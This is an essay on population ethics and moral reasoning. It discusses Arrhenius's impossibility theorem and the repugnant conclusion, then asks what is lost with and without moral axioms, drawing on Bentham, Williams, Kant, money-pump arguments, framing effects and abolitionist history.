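No ranking of populations satisfies all five. To see roughly why, assume that the numbers in condition 5 are the same whoever else exists, and start with an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Then make three changes:

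1. Give some of these people terrible lives and make everyone else slightly better off. Condition 2 lets a few people sink if enough others rise to excellent lives, and condition 3 lets us spread those gains thinly. So if enough people gain, the new world is at least as good.
2. Put a fixed number of excellent lives in place of all the drab ones and a few of the terrible ones. By condition 5, this is at least as good. It leaves some excellent lives and many terrible ones.
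3. Give everyone the same life, slightly better than the terrible ones. If the terrible lives greatly outnumbered the excellent ones, condition 3 implies that this is at least as good.

None of these changes made things worse, but together they turned a world of lives worth living into one where every life is awful. By condition 4, the first world is at least as good as a world where every life is slightly less awful than in the last. By condition 1, that world is better than the last. It follows that the first world is better than itself.

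Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives much shorter proofs of Arrhenius's results and corrects an apparent problem with this one.

The theorem assumes neither benign addition nor that every pair of populations can be compared. It is also a problem for people who accept the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has a million people at 100, and another has a million people at −100 and 201 million at 1. The totals are 100 million and 101 million, so anyone who adds up welfare must prefer the world with a million people in torment. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion, and condition 5 rules it out.

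The proof assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Without that assumption, we could satisfy all five conditions by ranking excellent lives above any number of drab ones. Parfit similarly suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see where an unbridgeable gap could occur. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Thornley accepts that denying the assumption avoids Arrhenius's theorems, but proves versions of them for risky choices without using it.

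### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion and argues that the intuition against it is unreliable. When people compare A with C, they tend to imagine living in each, and they would rather have a welfare of 100 than 3. This leaves out the 99 million people who exist only in C. People also find large numbers hard to imagine, so a billion years of pleasure seems hardly more attractive than a million. They also underestimate how small quantities add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half 50 times. Finally, people may try to picture a life barely worth living and instead picture one slightly worse than nothing.

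These explanations are plausible but incomplete. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) compares 10 people at a decent welfare level of 10 with 101 people at level 1, who barely survive in poverty. The second group has the higher total welfare, 101 to 100. A group of 101 people is easy to imagine, yet many would still choose the first group. The comparison with folded paper also assumes that the value of lives adds up as thickness does, which is what critics deny.

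Huemer has a better argument, based on an ordinary decision. Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third, who would have a good life but make the parents slightly worse off. A friend tells them that it would be better not to have the child, which sounds reasonable. They have the child, Sally, anyway, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, the friend says over dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would find this offensive and wrong, but it is the friend's earlier claim in the past tense. Huemer concludes that people give too little weight to those who don't exist yet. A critic could answer that affection for Sally distorts the second judgement, but even then at least one of these common reactions is mistaken.

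Someone can accept the conclusion without aiming for a world like C. If crowding eventually makes everyone much worse off, total welfare will be highest at some moderate population. But this doesn't make the very repugnant conclusion easier to accept, because it is also a claim about which world would be better, not which is likely.

### Counting lives differently

People who reject benign addition can rank worlds by average welfare, which puts A well ahead of B and C. But if we start with Sakamoto's 10 people at 10, adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. The average view therefore ranks adding one person whose life is worse than nothing above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit pointed out another odd implication of the average view, that whether a couple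 should have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

The average view can also prefer adding many drab lives to adding fewer excellent ones. Suppose a billion people already exist with an average welfare of 0. Adding a million people at 100 raises the average to about 0.10, but adding 300 million at 1 raises it to about 0.23. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls this "Repugnant Addition" and shows that it also affects variable-value views, on which an extra life counts for less as the population grows.

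Variable-value views have other problems. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that a wide class of these views can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by accepting the sadistic conclusion. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, find that under plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are, these views have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejected the total view as repugnant.

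Another proposal sets a critical level above zero, say 10, and counts each life by how far it is above or below that level. A life at 3 then counts as −7, so C is worse than A. But a million people at −100 count as −110 million, and 16 million people at 3 count as −112 million. By this count, a world where everyone has a life worth living would be worse than a world where everyone is in torment.

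Sakamoto has found a ranking that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying standard axioms about equality, efficiency and continuity. It adds a total that can approach but never pass a fixed ceiling to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is the nth root of the product of all n people's welfare. The geometric mean falls to zero if even one person has a welfare of zero, so a single neutral life could make a utopia of trillions rank much lower, and perhaps no improvement in the other lives could make up for it. Sakamoto considers this unacceptable, and proves that slightly stronger requirements bring the impossibility back.

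### Giving up transitivity or comparability

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels keep the judgements that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, and give up transitivity. Someone with these preferences can fall into a money pump, and when all three worlds are available, whichever they choose, they judge another better.

Huemer gives a further argument for transitivity. Suppose four outcomes form a circle, with W better than X, X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than W. Now imagine two of them happening in distant galaxies that don't affect each other. W and Y together should be better than X and Z together, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But X and Z together should also be better than W and Y together, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Temkin's side could deny that we can combine comparisons this way, but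 then even the most ordinary reasoning about separate goods becomes doubtful.

A circle can also come from the idea, which the philosopher Jan Narveson defended, that a world is better only if it is better for someone. On this view A is better than C, since the original million are much worse off in C and the other 99 million have no welfare in A to compare. Alarmingly, the idea also implies that creating ten billion people who would live in constant agony would be an improvement if it made everyone now alive slightly better off. Those people would otherwise have no welfare at all, so creating them would be worse for nobody.

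Parfit considered a less drastic response, in which adding people makes a world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. Jobs can be related in the same way. A job as a lawyer may be neither better nor worse than one as a musician, and a small rise in the lawyer's pay need not make it the better job. If A and B are incomparable in this way, C can be better than B without being better than A.

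But it is harder to call B incomparable with A when everyone in A would gain. Arrhenius's theorem also allows for incomparable populations, so anyone who uses this response must still reject one of the five conditions. They might say, for example, that a slight loss to one well-off person is sometimes incomparable with large gains to any number of people who are worse off. The ranking would also give no guidance to a government that had to choose between two incomparable populations.

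### Which premise should go

Carlson reports in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015) that Arrhenius is inclined to conclude that no satisfactory ranking of populations exists. The philosopher Simon Knutsson disagrees, because the theorems assume that some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering. Someone who denies this can reject condition 2 when the person who would get the slight benefit is in torment. But then easing that torment very slightly could matter more than giving a billion people excellent lives.

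In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that other features of the theory may turn out to be decisive. They think the fact that many plausible principles imply the repugnant conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, though they leave open whether there are other reasons for moral scepticism. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why it matters less than people thought. Some distrust the intuition against it, some think "a life worth living" has no clear meaning, and some note that theories that differ on it may have the same implications for every practical choice.

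The statement isn't a survey, so it doesn't show how common these opinions are among experts, but its signatories include both defenders of the total view and people who reject it. They also report that Parfit, late in life, called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, because people can't reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

People who judge each case separately can still run into these contradictions. The three-world argument needs only three judgements about particular worlds, together with transitivity. A particularist who thinks that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C has the same problem as Huemer's other readers. Their views were already in conflict before the derivation, whether or not they had noticed.

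A defender of inherited judgement could reply that people's moral feelings developed in families and villages, where nobody had to choose between populations of a million and a hundred million. We should expect these feelings to conflict in such unfamiliar cases, and that gives us little reason to distrust them in familiar ones. This is a good reply, but it also counts against the axioms, since benign addition seems obvious mainly because it works in familiar cases. The reply also doesn't explain conflicts that arise close to ordinary experience, as in Jon and Mary's decision about a third child.

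Mathematicians faced a similar problem around 1900, when they found that the natural principle "every condition determines a set" leads to a contradiction. They gave it up for weaker principles, such as Replacement, that preserved almost everything they wanted, rather than concluding that there were no truths about sets. Nobody has yet found a repair for population ethics that gives up so little.

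Logic doesn't determine which premise to reject, so people have to compare how sure they are of each, as in reflective equilibrium. Huemer thinks we should reject an intuition if it conflicts with other firm intuitions, if several independent arguments count against it, and if we can explain both why people might wrongly have it and why the opposite might be true. The intuition that A is better than C does fairly badly on these tests. But Huemer also allows that people can know an argument is wrong without finding the mistake, just as they know that things move despite Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. The very repugnant conclusion may be such a case. Many people will be surer that a vast number of drab lives can't make up for a million lives of torment than that Arrhenius's other conditions all hold, and they can reasonably conclude that one of those conditions is wrong before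 they know which.

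## What is lost without axioms and what is lost with them

Anyone who rejects a proof before finding its false premise is trusting a judgement they can't yet defend. Most people trust such judgements all the time. They keep promises and condemn cruelty without axioms, and they seem to manage. Some philosophers think these people run risks they haven't noticed, while others think someone with only axioms would be worse off.

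### Preferences that go in a circle

One risk is inconsistency. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a story about an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up for a title.

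She starts with A. The dean hints that she could have C instead for $20, and she pays. She then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer the same trades again.

She could avoid this by thinking ahead. If she knows that the dean will make these three offers and no more, she can see that once she has B, she will pay to get A back. Taking B would leave her with A and less money, which she likes less than C. So she pays $20 for C, which she prefers to A, and refuses the next offer.

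Gustafsson therefore describes a different set of offers, all of which she knows about in advance:

1. For $20, the dean will end the meeting and let her keep A.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and the meeting ends if she accepts.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B, so she would accept B. So refusing the first offer would leave her with B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

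Earlier versions of the money-pump argument assumed that people would still trust themselves to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption with a pump in which the recommended choice always ends the process.

She could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, agrees that nobody can exploit a person who does this, but denies that rationality requires it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational, because when the dean offers C she prefers C, and her earlier decision gives her no reason to choose something she likes less. That seems too strict. Many people think that deciding to do something gives them a little reason to do it, much as promising does, and someone who thinks so can keep her $20. But she still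 has a problem if the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells her to take one, because whichever she takes, she prefers another.

Circular preferences are a real fault, but repairing them takes much less than a set of moral axioms. Someone whose three preferences form a circle has to change one of them, and consistency doesn't determine which. Gustafsson defends most of the expected-utility axioms in a similar way, but a ruthless careerist could satisfy all of them.

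### When the wording changes the answer

People can also contradict themselves because they respond to the way someone describes a choice. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people to expect a disease that would kill 600, and asked them to choose between two programmes. Some read about lives saved and others about deaths:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
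|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. Some of the framing effect may come from people reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In 2014 David Mandel found no effect when the wording specified exact numbers, but Christina Chick and colleagues still found one in 2016 after removing the ambiguity. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect in philosophers too.

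The economist Thomas Schelling gave students a case in which the contradiction is harder to see. Suppose couples with children get a tax reduction. Should rich parents get a bigger reduction than poor parents? The students said no. Now suppose the standard tax is instead set for couples with children, and childless couples pay a surcharge. Should a poor childless couple pay as large a surcharge as a rich one? The students said no again. But at any given income, the reduction and the surcharge are both the difference between what a childless couple pays and what a couple with children pays. The first answer requires this difference to be no bigger for the rich than for the poor, and the second requires it to be bigger, so no tax law can satisfy both.

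A student with a principle about what the tax is for, such as that the state should cover the basic cost of raising a child, could reach the same answer under either description. Without such a principle, the student can still notice the contradiction when shown both versions together, but then has to decide which reaction to give up.

### New cases and strangers

In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle could keep people with kidney failure alive, but it had far fewer places than patients. Doctors ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven local people, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, chose among the rest. The members had no custom to follow and were given no rule. A 1962 report in *Life* magazine described them weighing candidates' income, education, dependants and churchgoing, and critics said they were saving people like themselves.

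An axiom would still have left the committee with a hard choice, because "save the most years of life" and "give everyone an equal chance" are both plausible and would have picked different patients. But the committee could have announced either one beforehand, and a rejected patient could then have checked whether it had been applied. Patients had no way to make that check when the committee relied only on the judgement of its seven members. A short list of published criteria would have given patients much of the same protection, even if the committee hadn't derived it from anything.

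A principle can also cover cases that custom ignores. In *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780*, Sverdlik (2024) describes a manuscript in which Bentham argues that the law should punish cruelty to animals, some forty years before England first passed such a law. Bentham thought that pain is bad whoever feels it, so a creature's skin color and number of legs don't matter. He also thought that killing an animal painlessly does it no harm, because animals don't know that they will die. Sverdlik points out that this doesn't fit Bentham's own theory, because if pleasure is good, a cow killed painlessly still loses the pleasant years it would have had. Sverdlik could show where Bentham had misapplied his theory because Bentham had stated it.

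Axioms might also help people who grew up with different customs to reason together. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams (1985) accepts this for people who are committed to living in one society, want agreement rather than victory, and want to state their principles publicly. He thinks they have good reason to build a theory by Rawls's method. But as the group grows to include people with other ways of life, they have fewer shared judgements to build on. Eventually they have only the idea of what any rational agent would have to reject, which Williams thinks settles very little. Parties who don't live in one society may need only a non-aggression treaty.

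People can sometimes agree on conclusions without agreeing on axioms. In 1947 UNESCO consulted thinkers from many traditions about human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that members of one meeting agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the next year with no votes against and eight abstentions. But several governments that voted for it went on ruling colonies, and people who disagreed about what it required had no agreed reasons to appeal to.

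### Bentham against antipathy

Bentham worried most about losing the power to criticise custom. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he attacked what he called the principle of sympathy and antipathy, on which people approve or condemn an act merely because they feel disposed to. He denied that this was a principle at all, because a principle should point to something outside the feeling that could justify it. Applied to criminal law, it amounts to "if you hate much, punish much". He thought it usually made punishments too harsh, because people can come to hate anyone whose tastes or opinions differ from theirs.

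Bentham's own standard also rests on moral intuitions. Williams identifies two, that everyone's good matters equally and that no other ethical consideration is basic. But Bentham needs only a standard independent of the particular hatred he is judging, and the effect on people's happiness usually is.

Around 1785, Bentham applied this standard to sex between men, for which English courts could sentence people to hang. Sverdlik takes the argument to concern consenting adults. In *Offences Against One's Self*, it runs roughly as follows:

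1. The law should punish an act only if the act does harm.
2. Both partners are willing and get pleasure from it, so it doesn't harm them.
3. Nobody else has reason to be afraid, because only willing people take part.
4. At worst, their example leads other people to do something equally harmless.
5. So the law has no reason to punish them.

Bentham then answers the usual claims about hidden harms. He disputes the claim that such men become weak, arguing that the practice was common among Greek and Roman soldiers. He answers the claim that it reduces the population by arguing that celibacy would do so more surely, so anyone who would burn these men for that reason should have monks roasted "alive by a slow fire". He also doubts that many women would lose husbands, because most of men's reasons for marrying would remain.

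The hardest objection comes from Bentham's own theory. Many people felt disgust at the thought of these acts, and Bentham admits that the pain of disgust counts as a harm. If enough people feel it, their total pain might outweigh the two men's pleasure, and the axiom would then support punishing them. Bentham answers that the disgust rests on prejudice and would fade if people understood the arguments. He also says that if dislike justified punishment, Protestants could not condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews.

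The second answer is persuasive, but it relies on the reader already being sure that burning Jews is wrong. Utility alone doesn't exclude the pleasure of a hostile crowd, and Sverdlik argues that Bentham never gave a good reason why the pleasure of a large enough crowd couldn't outweigh the victims' suffering.

The essay is still impressive evidence of what a principle can do. Bentham calls sex between men an "abomination" and a "miserable taste", so if he meant this, he reached his conclusion against his own feelings. But he was afraid to publish the essay, and it first appeared in 1978. England hanged fifty men for the offence between 1805 and 1832, carried out the last executions in 1835, and didn't legalise sex between men until 1967.

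### What "good" and "right" leave out

Bentham treated inherited moral feelings as suspect until someone could justify them. Williams objects that theorists who do this assume people have too many ethical ideas, some of which are mere prejudices. He thinks the real problem is that people have "not too many but too few".

Theorists reply that every practice needs a reason. Williams points out that a chain of reasons has to stop at a practice that has none, and if people must accept one unsupported practice, it is unclear why they shouldn't accept several. He also thinks nobody reasons in a single chain, even in science. People question some beliefs while relying on others, and never question all of them at once.

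Williams particularly wants to keep thick concepts such as treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate. Calling an act treacherous partly describes what happened and normally also gives people a reason to condemn it. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin because they barely describe the act.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept was a neutral description with "one ought not to do that" attached. If so, people could replace all their thick concepts without losing anything. Williams answers that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same acts. For example, a woman who tells a doctor about her friend's secret overdose and a man who entertains his friend's rival with that friend's secrets have both broken a confidence, but only the man is treacherous. To sort new cases correctly, someone has to understand why people value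 loyalty. An outsider can learn to do this without valuing loyalty, but has to be able to imagine caring about it.

If people stopped using thick concepts and said only that acts were right or wrong, they would say the same thing about the man who told his friend's secrets and a man who blocked a hospital entrance with his car: both acted wrongly. They could add the facts of each case, but they would no longer have a word from which children could learn which facts to notice, or from which the man could learn what he had to make up for.

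However, children who learn thick concepts can also learn to notice the wrong things. White Americans called black people "uppity" for expecting equal treatment, and to criticise that word someone has to ask whether expecting equal treatment is really bad. Williams describes an imaginary society that never questions its concepts, and argues that its members may have real ethical knowledge, in that they can apply those concepts correctly. If they start asking whether these are good concepts to live by, they may give them up and lose what they knew, so Williams concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". But reflection can do this with or without axioms, and some concepts, such as "uppity", are not worth keeping.

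### One thought too many

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which only one of two people could be rescued, Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings benefited thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin would have saved Fénelon even if the maid had been his own wife or mother, because he saw no "magic" in the word "my" that could justify favouring her.

Sidgwick and Hare hoped to avoid conclusions like this. They thought a utilitarian should approve of loving one's family and friends without calculating, because of the good it does. Williams thinks this leaves the theory at odds with the attachments it is supposed to justify. A utilitarian looking at friendship from the outside sees a device for producing happiness, but it works only if the friends value each other for their own sake, and so don't see it that way.

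Sidgwick accepted that it might be best if most people didn't know the utilitarian justification for their values. Williams calls this "Government House utilitarianism", because it resembles the outlook of colonial rulers. Hare instead expected the same person to think as a utilitarian in moments of calm reflection and to follow simpler principles the rest of the time. Williams doubts that anyone who alternated in this way could be deeply committed to a friend.

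Williams's best-known objection comes from a 1976 essay. A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. A philosopher might defend his choice to save her by citing a principle that people may save their spouses in such situations. Williams says that if the man needed this principle as well as the thought that she was his wife, he had "one thought too many". The objection applies even though the principle gives the right answer.

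The American philosopher Peter Railton replied in 1984 that people can have a principle without acting on it directly. A husband can help his wife simply because he loves her, and still be someone who would change his behaviour if he found it was seriously harming others. This seems right, and some situations call for the extra thought. A manager who hires his wife over a better candidate, and thinks only "she's my wife", should have thought further. So people can have axioms and still love their families, provided they don't try to derive everything they do for their families from those axioms.

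### The murderer at the door

Kant's essay "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" (1797) shows what can happen when someone trusts a derivation too much. The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant had complained that an absolute duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. It would even forbid lying to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in your house. Kant accepted this consequence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

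1. Contracts, and the rights based on them, depend on people being able to trust what others declare.
2. Any lie makes declarations in general less trustworthy, so it wrongs humanity even if it harms nobody in particular.
3. A duty on which all contracts depend can't have exceptions, because then nobody could rely on it.
4. So someone who can't avoid answering must tell the murderer the truth.

Kant adds that a liar may be responsible for unexpected results. If you say your friend has gone out, and he has in fact slipped out of the window, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street.

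The conclusion follows, but the third line is false. People rely on contracts even though courts release anyone who signed at gunpoint. Careful reasoning from a false premise doesn't correct it, so Constant's example should have led Kant to re-examine his premises. Someone with no theory would probably have lied and saved the friend.

In 1986 Korsgaard argued that Kant's universal-law test permits this lie. The murderer assumes the householder doesn't know what he is planning, so he would believe the answer even if everybody lied to murderers. If she is right, the fault lay in a premise Kant added rather than in his basic principle. Korsgaard could look for that fault because Kant had written his reasoning down, whereas a person who just feels that lying is always wrong gives critics much less reasoning to examine.

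Williams finds a similar fault in the philosopher Michael Tooley's argument that killing a newborn baby doesn't violate certain duties, because those duties are owed only to persons and newborns are not persons. Williams objects that "person" sounds like a definite class but depends on features that come in degrees, such as self-consciousness and responsibility. Any cut-off is therefore at least as arbitrary as the ordinary distinction between a foetus and a baby, which the theory was supposed to improve on. Tooley could reply that people once defended distinctions of race and sex as ordinary too, so Williams has to explain how to criticise those without a theory.

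### Criticism without axioms

Williams considers an employer who won't hire women. If the employer claims to want only intelligence and reliability, then rejecting an intelligent and reliable woman is inconsistent. But he can easily say that he wants someone intelligent, reliable and male, and then his refusal can no longer be criticized as inconsistent.

Williams would ask an employer who favors men for a job what he is trying to do. If he wants someone to do the job well, being male is irrelevant. Usually such an employer won't admit his real reason and will invent another, and then the right criticism is that he is deceiving himself. These responses don't need an ethical theory. They work well against people who want the job done, but less well against someone who openly believes that women belong at home and is willing to lose money for it. Williams would say that he is unjust. If he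 rejects that criticism, an axiom about equality won't persuade him either, since he can reject that too.

Much of the loss that seems to come from lacking axioms really comes from not reflecting. The academic could have fixed her preferences by comparing them, and Schelling's students only needed to see both descriptions of the tax. Similarly, Kant went wrong by refusing to reconsider a premise, and most of the damage to personal ties comes from having only axioms.

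Two losses are harder to make up for by reflection alone. The rejected patients in Seattle needed a public standard, and private reflection by the committee, however careful, would not have given them one. Reflection also needs something to direct it where almost everyone shares the same disgust. A humane person in Bentham's England might have pitied a man on the gallows and still thought he deserved to hang. Bentham got further by asking who had been harmed. To do this he needed a principle about punishment, but someone could accept that principle without deriving the rest of morality from it.

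### How reformers won

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a protest against slavery. They argued from the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, whatever their descent or colour. The Quakers who received the protest already professed this rule, and the conclusion follows easily from it. They passed the protest to higher meetings, which set it aside. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

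Slavery's defenders could also derive their position from principles. Some argued from the Bible, and Locke had held that the victors in a just war could enslave their captives.

The British campaign against the slave trade, which began in 1787, relied heavily on making people feel what slavery was like. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Campaigners also distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showing hundreds of people packed side by side. In 1792 almost 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Parliament ended the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire, with £20 million in compensation for the owners and nothing for the slaves.

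In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting, until the American Revolution gave them reasons to prove their nation's virtue. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah similarly argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the arguments against slavery were familiar long before the abolition campaign, and that a changing sense of honour moved people to act on them. Enslaved people also forced change by rebelling, most successfully in what is now Haiti from 1791.

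Arguments from principle were clearly not enough, but the medallion also contained one. Its audience had grown up believing that people owe something to their brothers, and its argument was that this belief applied to someone they had left out. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did much the same in 1852 when he held American listeners to their own Declaration of Independence. These reformers extended people's sympathies by drawing new conclusions from principles those people had inherited.

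Principles played a more visible part in legalising sex between men, a reform Bentham had wanted. In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising it in private between consenting men, arguing that there should be an area of private morality that is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may use the law to defend its shared morality, and he took widespread disgust seriously as a sign of what a society couldn't tolerate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered with arguments close to Bentham's and Mill's. But the government had set up the committee after well-publicised trials that led many people to pity the defendants, and supporters of the 1967 law that made the change often asked Parliament for compassion rather than equality.

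The effects of argument and sympathy are hard to separate in history, but an experiment can separate them on a small scale. In 2021 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer reported on 730 students who read and discussed a short argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, which starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Half the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film had no detectable effect on this increase. Among the students whose campus food purchases the researchers could track, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent, while it stayed the same in a comparison group. The film may have strengthened the effect on purchases, but the sample was too small to be sure.
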